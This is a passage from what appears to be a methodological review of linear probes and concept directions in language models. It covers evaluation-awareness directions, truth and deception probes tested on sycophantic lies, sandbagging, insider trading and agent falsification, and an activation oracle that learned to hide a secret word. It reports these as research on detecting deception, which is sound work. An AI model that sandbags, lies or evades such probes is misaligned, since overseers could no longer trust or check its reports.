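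Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect rose by about 0.056 for each 0.1 rise in the cosine. Part of this relationship could again come from the grouping, since more biased answers put more plausibility into the validity direction. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that adding the plausibility direction could reverse a model's answers about validity, and that adding the validity direction could reverse its answers about plausibility. This result doesn't depend on the correlation across models, and it suggests that the overlap affects the answers.

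### Separating four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how well several methods separate concepts when every label is known. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. Then they made pairs of concepts increasingly correlated in the training data, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. In both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on uncorrelated data were accurate on their own concept and close to chance on the others. The probes' scores tracked their own concept about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well beyond that.

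This threshold may not apply to natural text. Klein's middle setting, ρ = 0.7, corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, but food edits still moved the service score by 0.15 to 0.54 of the gap for Qwen's most accurate directions. Sentences generated from a grammar are simpler than reviews, and the four concepts may overlap less in the model than opinions about the same restaurant's food and service do.

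Mueller and colleagues also examined features from sparse autoencoders. Each concept was spread over about ten features, but most features responded to only one concept. Even so, when they strongly amplified the feature most correlated with each concept, other concepts often changed too. They measured selectivity by dividing the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all the others, and the average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and types of autoencoder.

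These ratios look worse than they are, because the sum covers every value of the other concepts, such as "past tense" and "science". A sentiment feature has eight such values, so a selectivity of 0.25 means the average effect on each was about half the effect on the intended value. That is still a large side effect for a feature that seemed to respond to a single concept.

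## Does the direction survive a change of wording or of text?

The researcher's choices can also introduce a nuisance. To find a direction for "being evaluated", the researcher has to write text that announces a test, which could be worded in many ways, and choose other texts to try the direction on. If the direction represents the concept, it should still work when either the wording or the choice of texts changes.

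### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six evaluation framings, which announce an evaluation, and six deployment framings, which describe ordinary use. For example, one evaluation framing describes "a supervised trial environment" in which people watch for misbehaviour, and one deployment framing describes a private chat that nobody records or grades. Noël put all twelve around the same task texts and computed a difference of means for every pair of an evaluation framing and a deployment framing, which gave 36 directions per model. Because the tasks are identical, any difference between the directions comes from the framings.

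In ten small open models, directions computed from the same pair of framings but separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions computed from different pairs of framings averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is so high partly because the tasks are identical under both framings and cancel in the subtraction, so even a single task gives nearly the full direction. Using more tasks would not bring the directions from different framings closer together.

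The average cosine of 0.37 is somewhat inflated by pairs of directions that share a framing. About 27% of the directions' variance is common to all 36, 40% depends on the evaluation framing and 32% on the deployment framing. By these figures, two directions should have a cosine of about 0.67 (0.27 + 0.40) if they share an evaluation framing, about 0.59 if they share a deployment framing, and only 0.27 if they share neither. Each direction has five partners of each of the first two types and 25 of the third, which gives the average of 0.37. Two researchers who each write their own framings should therefore expect a cosine closer to 0.27.

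### A trend that changes sign

Directions that point different ways can still rank examples similarly, so Noël also measured how well each direction separates 400 prompts from a public dataset, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. Separation here means the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

Two earlier studies used the same dataset to compare models of different sizes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that separation rises with size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no consistent rise. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest, and in Qwen2.5 it went up and down.

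Noël could produce either trend in four Qwen2.5 models by changing the framing. The three rows below use the same evaluation framing and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
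| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. The range of these correlations would not mean much by itself, because four points give very little evidence about a trend. If the four separations were normally distributed and independent of size, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely.

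The trends repeat across different prompts, which is better evidence. Noël computed the slope for each pair of framings on separate halves of the 400 prompts, and the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts in each half. Chance in the choice of prompts therefore explains little of the difference between framings. But both halves use the same four models, so the slopes could be specific to those models and not hold at other sizes. Either way, one pair of framings can't establish how separation changes with size. Positive and negative correlations between size and separation also appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although 83% of the correlations in OLMo-2 were positive.

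Critics could object that Noël chose unusually varied framings. Noël replies that the correlations from both published studies lie within the range found across the 36 framings. This is a weak defence because that range, −0.99 to +0.94, would contain almost any correlation.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists use generalizability theory for measurements that depend on choices like these. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018) applied it to creativity tests, where a person's score depends on the task and on who rates the answers. In the theory's terms, the person is the object of measurement, and the tasks and raters are facets. In Noël's experiment, the model is the object, and the framings and test items are facets.

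The theory divides the variance of the reported number among these sources. Suppose model A has a separation of 0.20 under one framing and 0.30 under a second, while model B has 0.10 and 0.20. Switching to the second framing adds 0.10 to both separations, so A stays ahead by 0.10. The variance here comes from the models and the framings, and either framing gives the right comparison.

Now suppose A has 0.20 under the first framing and 0.10 under the second, while B has 0.10 and 0.20. The two models have the same average, and so do the two framings. All the variance comes from an interaction, meaning that the models respond differently to the same change of framing. If only one framing were tested, one model would look clearly better, but which one would depend on the framing.

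With items as a third source, the reported number is a sum:

separation = overall mean + model + framing + items + (model × framing) + (model × items) + (framing × items) + remainder

If these effects are independent, the total variance is the sum of seven variances, one for each term after the mean. A researcher can estimate them by testing every model with every framing on every set of items. For ranking models, only the terms that involve the model matter, because the others add the same amount to every model. The remainder counts among them, since it includes the interaction of all three. The generalizability coefficient measures how far a ranking would hold up with new framings and items:

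Eρ² = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × items)/n + V(remainder)/(kn)]

Here k is the number of framings and n is the number of item sets that the researcher averages over. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking is perfectly repeatable, and Hass and colleagues treat 0.80 as the standard to reach.

In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. With one pair of framings and one set of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Adding items hardly helps, because it does not reduce the variance from the interaction between model and framing. Noël's figures imply that this variance is about 47 times the variance between models, so even unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 1/(1 + 47), or 0.021. Adding framings does reduce it. With the number of items unchanged, unlimited framings would raise the coefficient to 0.54.

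That is still below 0.80, possibly because these four models hardly differ. Their separations, averaged over all 36 pairs, differ by at most 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published figures. If four models were equally good at recognising tests, the model's share of the variance should be zero, so the 0.8% is not a defect in itself. The problem is that a study with one framing would still report differences between the models.

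The exact share is also uncertain because it comes from only four models. It was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, where the coefficient reached 0.26. In all three families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the variance between models.

Details that papers rarely report can matter as much as the framing. Noël wrote 12 versions of the measurement that all fit the published description but differed in details such as line breaks, the tokens averaged and the layers searched. When Noël added these versions as another facet, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

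Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also found a large effect of wording on deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions to be honest or dishonest, the factual statements, the layer and the token position. The choice of instruction pair explained about 71% of the variance in AUROC in both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, while no other choice explained more than 6%. They analysed each model separately, so these figures don't show whether the wording would change a ranking of models.

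### Directions that carry no information about evaluation

A ranking can be repeatable and still be unrelated to evaluation. To check for this, Noël used Manek's set of about 200 questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Each question appears with two opposite answers, and the direction is the average difference between their activations. Noël randomly swapped the answers within pairs and repeated the search over layers, much as Vicidomini did for truth.

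These scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published separations in four Qwen2.5 models. For the largest model, Manek's published separation was 0.190, while scrambled directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of two prompt formats Noël used. Manek's released code contains both formats and does not record which one produced the results. No model's unscrambled direction beat its scrambled directions by two standard deviations in both formats, though one model's did in one format and two other models' did in the other.

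Scrambled directions do so well because of the test prompts. The prompts labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as ordinary use are real user requests. Word counts alone separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. The groups probably differ along many directions, as Yen's claims did, and a direction gets full credit even if it ranks them in the wrong order. A better test set would use the same format for both labels.

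### What remains of the two published studies

The correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues found between separation and model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël subtracted the separation that a search over many layers would produce by chance. This is a fairly weak test, because it was the only correction Noël could apply; he could not try scrambled directions on those 15 models. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, possibly from exposure to test data during training. The framing could also have produced the anomaly, since small Qwen2.5 models had higher separations than large ones under exactly half the pairs of framings in Noël's experiment.

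Manek also reported that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones, such as from 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 3% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter one. Noël found that the AUROC is nearly the same at many layers. Drawing a new sample of items moved the best layer by a median of 26% of the network's depth, and by up to 83%. Manek's shift is larger than that, so it may be real, but a single best layer per model is too unstable to establish it.

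Noël limits the conclusion to the estimator, which is the difference of means computed with a framing that the method doesn't specify. The experiment doesn't show that models fail to represent being evaluated, and it doesn't undermine every result about evaluation prompts. For example, Heidari and colleagues found that such prompts are separable within each of six models, a result that doesn't depend on ranking the models.

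### Moving a truth direction to new statements

A new kind of text is a harder test than a new framing. The AUROC of Scherbakov and colleagues' story directions barely fell in new languages and genres, but the same two language models had written all the stories. Studies of truth and deception have tested larger changes in the text.

In some layers, adding "not" to statements reverses how a truth direction ranks true and false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on new plain statements and on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 1 on the plain statements and close to 0 on the negated ones. A direction that tracked only whether the city and the country belong together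 would produce this result, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. Testing on plain statements alone would not have shown this difference between layers.

An AUROC close to 0 is at least easy to recognise as a failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested probes on negated statements, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization, which is a very low bar because 0.5 is chance level.

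Changing the subject of the statements affected Poulis and colleagues' probes less than changing how much work it took to check them. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

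When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. However, directions found on sums then transferred better to facts, reaching an AUROC of 1.0.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC on these lies was about 0.55, compared with over 0.95 for a probe trained on them.

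Researchers disagree about what such a failure means. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes failed to transfer between question-answering datasets and took this as evidence against a universal truth signal. Ying and colleagues disagree with that inference because a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on every one. So a general direction can exist even if training on one kind of text doesn't find it.

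Ying and colleagues also found that a weighted cosine between the direction from the old texts and the one from the new texts predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine predicted it much less well (R² = 0.56). Their weights come from the covariance of the test activations, which makes the weighted cosine equal to the correlation between the two directions' scores on the test texts. The close fit is therefore unsurprising, since one of the two directions already separates those texts. But it shows why a wide angle alone, like the 68 degrees in Noël's experiment, isn't enough to tell whether two directions behave differently, because they may differ mostly in dimensions where the activations hardly vary.

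### Moving a deception direction to new situations

A test that changes only the topic is easy to pass. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers (AUROC 1.00). But all the lies came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

Three other studies also changed the situation. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Natarajan and colleagues applied a standard probe, trained on instructions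 to be honest or deceptive, to ten datasets from other researchers. The last column gives the AUROC of probes trained on the new kind of text, which shows how much a linear probe could have recovered.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Trained on the new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luikham | Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Luikham | Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 | 0.981 |
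| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Honesty instructions | Ten outside datasets | 0.374–0.984 | at least 0.993 on nine |

Luikham's probes transferred better from spontaneous lies to instructed ones than the other way round. One reason may be that the instruction determined the labels for instructed lies, so a probe trained on them could partly learn to detect the instruction, which is not possible with spontaneous lies.

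Yoo and Skapars showed that their poor results came from the choice of direction. They kept the role-play training data but limited the probe to a few principal components of the activations, which they selected using labelled examples of the new situation. The AUROC for sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. This measures what is possible, but the method can't be used in a new situation, where there are no labels. When a language model picked the components from descriptions instead, the AUROC was only 0.662 for sandbagging but rose from 0.706 to 0.881 for the insider-trading report.

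The 0.374 in the last row is worse than chance, so on that dataset the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about a faulty aircraft truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe responds when the model departs from what its role requires.

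They also trained probes for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. They used the test labels to choose, which inflates the gain, but the choice was not all luck. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

A probe that transfers well to realistic cases can still miss most of them when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe on the open model GLM-4.7-Flash to detect falsification in transcripts of Gemini agents that used software tools under pressure. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 19% of the transcripts with falsification.

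### Other people's labels

Researchers who write both the training and the test examples may build the same habits into each. Datasets that others have labelled avoid this, but they differ a lot, even for the same concept. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) used three such datasets for sentiment, one for political leaning and two for depression. Probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 on Reddit Depression, depending on the layer, but only 0.60 to 0.64 on Clinical Depression.

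Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues both trained and tested these probes on the outside datasets, so the figures don't show whether a direction from their own 100 sentence pairs would transfer. They are still a useful baseline for testing one. A depression direction that scored 0.62 on Clinical Depression would do about as well as a probe trained on that dataset, while the same score on Reddit Depression would be a clear failure.

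### What to report

A report on a concept direction should give the wording and score of each of several framings. An average would hide the spread, which readers need to judge whether the wording matters. If both the positives and the negatives have a framing, the researcher should vary both and test every combination. Noël estimates that comparing models takes about nine or ten pairs of framings, provided the models differ. If the differences are as small as those in Qwen2.5, no number of framings would be enough without more items.

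The report also needs at least one test set from another source, along with the AUROC of a probe trained on that set. Scrambled directions should go through the same search over layers as the real one. For a single model, one sentence could give the result, as in this invented example: "The direction's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.88 across nine pairs of framings, compared with 0.62 for scrambled directions, and it was 0.74 on another group's labelled texts, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on those texts."

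## If a direction fails the test, does the model lack the concept?

A low AUROC may mean that the model doesn't encode the concept, but it may also result from a flawed test. The activations may come from the wrong layer or token position. The examples may be too few or express the concept poorly, or the negatives may provide the wrong contrast. The model may also encode the concept in a form that no single direction captures.

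Two studies from November 2026 show how much these choices can matter. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed directions for mathematical concepts. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, trained probes to identify steps on a path through a puzzle.

| Choice | Study and measure | Worse choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | Gangloff, AUROC | Last token: 0.72–0.79 | Average over tokens: 0.95–0.97 |
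| Negatives | Gangloff, AUROC | Non-mathematical texts: 0.60 | All the other concepts: 0.75 |
| Layer | Sion, accuracy (chance 0.08) | Layer 56: 0.40 | Layer 40: 0.75 |
| Training examples | Sion, accuracy (chance 0.08) | About 218: 0.39 | About 852: 0.75 |

Poor examples limit the score of even a perfect direction. If 30% of the positives don't express the concept and score like negatives, the best AUROC to expect is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

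A model can encode a concept without representing it as a single direction. Suppose the positives have activations at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the negatives at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and the AUROC is 0.5 along every direction. A classifier that compares the absolute values of the two coordinates would still separate the groups perfectly. But a failed linear probe is weak evidence for this kind of encoding. In the Othello model, linear probes did poorly at distinguishing black stones from white only because the model instead encoded whether each stone belonged to the current player or the opponent.

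### Can the information be missing at all?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the 2020 paper that criticised control tasks, also makes a more basic argument. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* measures what an activation R reveals about a label T by their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Processing data can't add information about the label, so activations computed from a text S reveal at most as much as S does. But if every text produces different activations, the text also follows from the activations, and the same rule applies in reverse:

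I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The two quantities must therefore be equal, which means that the activations contain exactly as much information about the concept as the text.

In 2020, researchers assumed that different texts produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for standard left-to-right language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the starting weights are random and training uses gradient descent, two different prompts have different activations at the last token with probability one. They also compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same activations in any model they tried. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens, they recovered every token from the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidates for each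 token until one reproduces the activation at that position.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. This is correct, but it is also true of a network with random weights, and of any property that the text determines, such as whether its number of letters is odd. If "encoded" meant only that the information is present, every such model would encode every such property, and we would learn nothing by asking whether a model has a concept.

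The usual reply is to define information relative to a reader with limited abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption as an example. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. For a family V of permitted readers, they define usable information as

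I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest average of −log p(correct label) that any reader in V can achieve from R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can achieve without R. In the example with four activations, a linear reader can't do better than giving each label a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. For readers that may square the coordinates, it is the full 1 bit. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. A trained network can therefore make a concept easier to read than it was in the text, which is what most researchers hope to find with a probe.

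The number of labelled examples also limits what a probe can recover. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) treats the probe as a Bayesian learner that updates with each example. With very few examples, a learner that uses the high-dimensional activations of BERT, an early language model, can predict worse than one that ignores them and relies on how common each label is. The 2020 paper had already acknowledged that ease of extraction might be the better thing to study, but did not define it.

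A failed test may mean only that one kind of reader, given a certain number of examples, didn't recover the concept from one layer and position. The failure may reflect the reader's limits more than what the activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They then trained activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, on these models. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret word. A linear probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the oracle had learned not to report it.

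### Directions for 201 mathematical concepts

Mathematics is useful for studying failed tests because definitions settle how concepts are related. Gangloff's 201 concepts include 101 structures, such as group, tree and square, as well as techniques, theorems and particular objects. For each concept, a language model wrote up to 90 short texts that used it. The model was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Gangloff recorded activations at the last token of each text in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each concept vector is the average activation for one concept minus the average over all concepts.

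From about a quarter of the way through the network to the second-to-last layer, these vectors separated texts about their concept from other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79. A baseline built from counts of words and word pairs reached 0.98. Within groups of texts that the baseline scored about equally, the concept vectors still reached 0.59 to 0.64, so their ranking does not simply match the baseline's. But the baseline reached 0.86 within those groups, from the small differences that remained in its scores.

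Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.97, still below the baseline. Much of this gain probably comes from vocabulary, because averaging the input vectors, before the network has combined any words, already gave 0.90 to 0.91.

### Squares and quadrilaterals

Gangloff then tested whether the vectors reflect how the concepts are related. In the inclusion graph, an arrow runs from one structure to another if every example of the first is also an example of the second, leaving out arrows that follow from others. Every square is a rectangle, every rectangle is a parallelogram and every parallelogram is a quadrilateral, so "quadrilateral" lies three arrows from "square". The main measure for such a pair is a ratio:

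r(square → quadrilateral) = average score of texts about squares / average score of texts about quadrilaterals

The ratio divides the average score of texts about squares by the average score of texts about quadrilaterals. Both averages use the vector for "quadrilateral" and subtract the average text's score. The ratio is 1 if texts about squares score as high as texts about quadrilaterals, and 0 if they score the same as the average text.

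Containment holds if r(square → quadrilateral) is higher than the ratio for an unrelated pair at the same distance. "Parallelogram" and "triangle" are such a pair, since they are also three steps apart (through "quadrilateral" and "polygon") but neither includes the other. Directionality holds if r(square → quadrilateral) is higher than r(quadrilateral → square). It should be, because a text about squares is also about quadrilaterals, but the reverse need not be true.

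The ratios fell with distance, as these averages for a seven-billion-parameter model show:

| Distance in the graph | One concept includes the other | Neither includes the other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The vectors therefore reflect how close two concepts are. Word statistics showed the same decline, and the decline disappeared when Gangloff controlled for them.

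The vectors did not reliably show inclusion. Across 520 pairs of structures, the containment AUROC was 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the model and layer. The expected direction had the higher ratio in 54 to 59% of pairs. Every confidence interval included chance. A modest containment effect is still possible, because the interval for the model in the table runs from 0.43 to 0.66 and its averages lean the expected way at all three distances.

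The directionality test has a different weakness. Both ratios have the same numerator, the dot product of the two concept vectors, so they can differ only in their denominators, which estimate the vectors' squared lengths. When the dot product is positive, the result therefore depends only on whether the more general concept has the shorter vector. A difference of means has little chance of passing, whatever the model represents.

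### What the concept vectors missed

To find out whether the models themselves lacked this information, Gangloff tested whether they represent which objects belong to which structures. The integers form a group under addition, and this group is abelian because the order of addition makes no difference. The rearrangements of three objects also form a group, called S₃, but it is not abelian because the order in which they are applied matters. S₃ is therefore a near miss for "abelian group", since it belongs to the broader structure but not the narrower one.

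The ordinary concept vector got this case backwards, scoring texts about the non-abelian group S₃ higher along "abelian group" than texts about the whole numbers (ℤ). This is probably because S₃ is the standard first example of a group in which order matters, so texts about it discuss order a lot. The vector seems to measure what a text is about, regardless of whether the object has the property. It also gave nearly the same score to "ℤ is a field" and "ℤ is not a field".

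Gangloff then trained a linear probe on the last token of 2,604 true and false statements of this kind. For each structure, the probe learned only from statements about other structures, so it couldn't memorise which objects belong to the structure being tested. With near misses as the non-members, it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the seven-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter model. The same probe trained on word counts scored 0.20. A probe with information about the object but not the structure scored 0.41 to 0.43, so the successful probe must have used information about both.

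A difference of means could also find some of this information. Gangloff used questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and read the activation at the object's name, before the structure's name appears. The new direction was the average activation for members of the structure minus the average for other objects. The table gives the AUROC for separating members from other objects, with each object excluded when calculating the new direction used to score it.

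| Test and model | Ordinary concept vector | Direction from questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, 7 billion parameters | 0.45–0.49 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Questions, 32 billion parameters | 0.44–0.52 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Texts about the objects, 7 billion | 0.48–0.61 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Texts about the objects, 32 billion | 0.54–0.59 | 0.73–0.89 |

The models therefore held information about membership that the ordinary vectors missed. The new direction differs from those vectors in its texts, token position and contrast. Gangloff did not vary these separately, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

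The new direction also failed a harder test. Gangloff chose six minimal contrasts, each pairing an object that belongs to a structure with one that belongs only to a broader structure. For "abelian group", the pair was the whole numbers and S₃. On texts about the objects, the new direction got at most two of the six contrasts right, so its high AUROC may come mostly from objects that are easier to tell apart. On statements, the probe got 66 to 68 of 72 comparisons from these contrasts right in the smaller model and all 72 in the larger one. The probe is therefore better evidence that the models represent inclusion.

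Six contrasts are too few for a precise estimate, and all the texts in the membership tests came from a language model or a template. Gangloff repeated the separation and inclusion tests on Wikipedia articles. Word statistics again separated the concepts better, and results on the inclusion test were again close to chance.

### Weak steering

Adding the concept vectors while the models wrote had little effect. In the larger model, the vector for a broader concept raised the score along that vector only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 times the typical activation length, and the text became incoherent above that range. In the smaller model, on texts about a narrower concept, the vector raised the frequency of the broader concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words.

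One reason may be that these vectors are nearly at right angles to the directions that most strongly make the model write the concepts' names. The median cosine between the two was 0.01 to 0.02, compared with averages of 0.06 to 0.09 for emotions.

Gangloff also had a language model judge whether steering made answers to everyday questions, such as how many seconds are in a week, more about the concept. The judge detected almost no change. To check that it could detect one, Gangloff inserted a single sentence about the concept, without naming it, into ordinary answers. When the judge detected any difference, it usually detected the sentence, even though the sentence moved the score along the concept vector less than steering had. The judge's verdict on steering is therefore informative for these questions. For texts about a narrower concept, the judge did not recognise such sentences, so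 its failure to detect an effect there is weak evidence that there was none.

### Positive controls

The inserted sentences are a positive control, a case where the researcher knows there is something to find and checks that the method finds it. Suppose a direction passes the test 5% of the time when the model doesn't encode the concept, and only 20% of the time when it does. A failure is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, times as likely without the concept as with it, which is almost no evidence that the model lacks the concept. If the pass rate for encoded concepts is 90% instead, the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. A positive control helps show whether that pass rate is high or low.

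Sion needed such a control to interpret a failed probe in a model that could do the task. The study tested whether a model that chooses between two paths also represents the path it rejects. Each prompt listed rules leading from one labelled state to the next, with rewards at the ends, and the model had to choose a path by answering A or B. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in all 60 two-step puzzles and in 48 of 60 four-step puzzles.

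A probe had to pick the second state on the rejected path from six candidates, using the activation just before the answer. To succeed, it had to be right in both versions of a puzzle, so random guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time. Sion fixed the probe and the success criterion in advance. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

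This failure is very weak evidence that the model ignores the path it rejects. Sion found that the same type of probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to an action. The probe represented each candidate state by the fixed input vectors of its label, which carry no information about the state's place in the puzzle.

Using activations from the prompt to represent the candidates raised paired accuracy to about 0.69, but this result was also hard to interpret. Each puzzle had only two states at the second step, so a probe could identify the chosen state and pick the other. A control that did this scored 0.82.

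In the final design, the rejected path split into a rewarded branch and a dead end, and the two versions of each puzzle swapped their positions. The probe had to identify the rewarded branch, for which chance accuracy was 0.5. As a positive control, it also had to identify the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates with at least 0.80 accuracy.

| | First attempt | Better layer, more examples |
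|---|---|---|
| Positive control: first state on the chosen path | 0.399 | 0.886 |
| Target: rewarded branch of the rejected path | 0.479 | 0.521 |

The two attempts gave almost the same result for the target, but only the second is informative. The first was inconclusive because the probe also failed the control. Sion then used the control, instead of the target, to choose the layer, and tested the probe on new puzzles. This time the probe passed the control, and it also identified, with an accuracy of 0.756, how the chosen path continued. The 95% interval for the target was 0.480 to 0.557, so a probe of this kind probably can't do much better than chance there.

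Even this result does not show that the model lacks a representation of the rejected path. The first control is easier than the target, and a probe could pass both controls and still miss a signal that is weaker or encoded differently. The prompt's layout also mattered. In the main test, the rules that differed between versions came after the candidates' labels. When they came before the labels, the probe's accuracy on the rejected path was 0.703.

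## Does the model use what the direction reads?

Suppose a layer of a small network produces two numbers, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is 1 for formal texts and 0 for all others. If the next layer computes the output as 3h₁, the direction (0, 1) separates formal from informal texts perfectly, but h₂ has no effect on the output. If the next layer computes 3h₁ + 2h₂ instead, the network does use formality. Both networks produce the same h₁ and h₂ for every text, so a test that only scores examples along the direction gives the same result for both, however good the examples are.

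Large models probably carry a lot of information that they don't use to predict a given word, because their activations preserve so much of the prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that quotes an insult from a harassment report. The model may represent the insult as toxic and still predict a harmless next word, such as "removed". Only ablation or steering can show whether a direction matters to the output.

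### Removing a direction and adding it

Ablation removes the activation's component along the unit vector u:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

Steering adds a multiple of u:

h′ = h + αu

With u = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 3) scores 3.6. Ablation changes it to (−0.16, 0.12), which scores 0. Steering the original activation with α = 5 gives (5, 7), which scores 8.6. The later layers then continue from the new activation.

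Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the information along u, and steering tests whether a change along u is enough to change the output. If a model uses a direction when it gives in to a user, removing the direction should make it give in less and adding it should make it give in more. Both effects together are stronger evidence than either alone.

Ablation can change the output even when the model doesn't use the concept. If every text scores between 10 and 12 along u, a score of 0 is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and that alone may change the output. Setting the score to its average over many texts, instead of to 0, reduces this problem.

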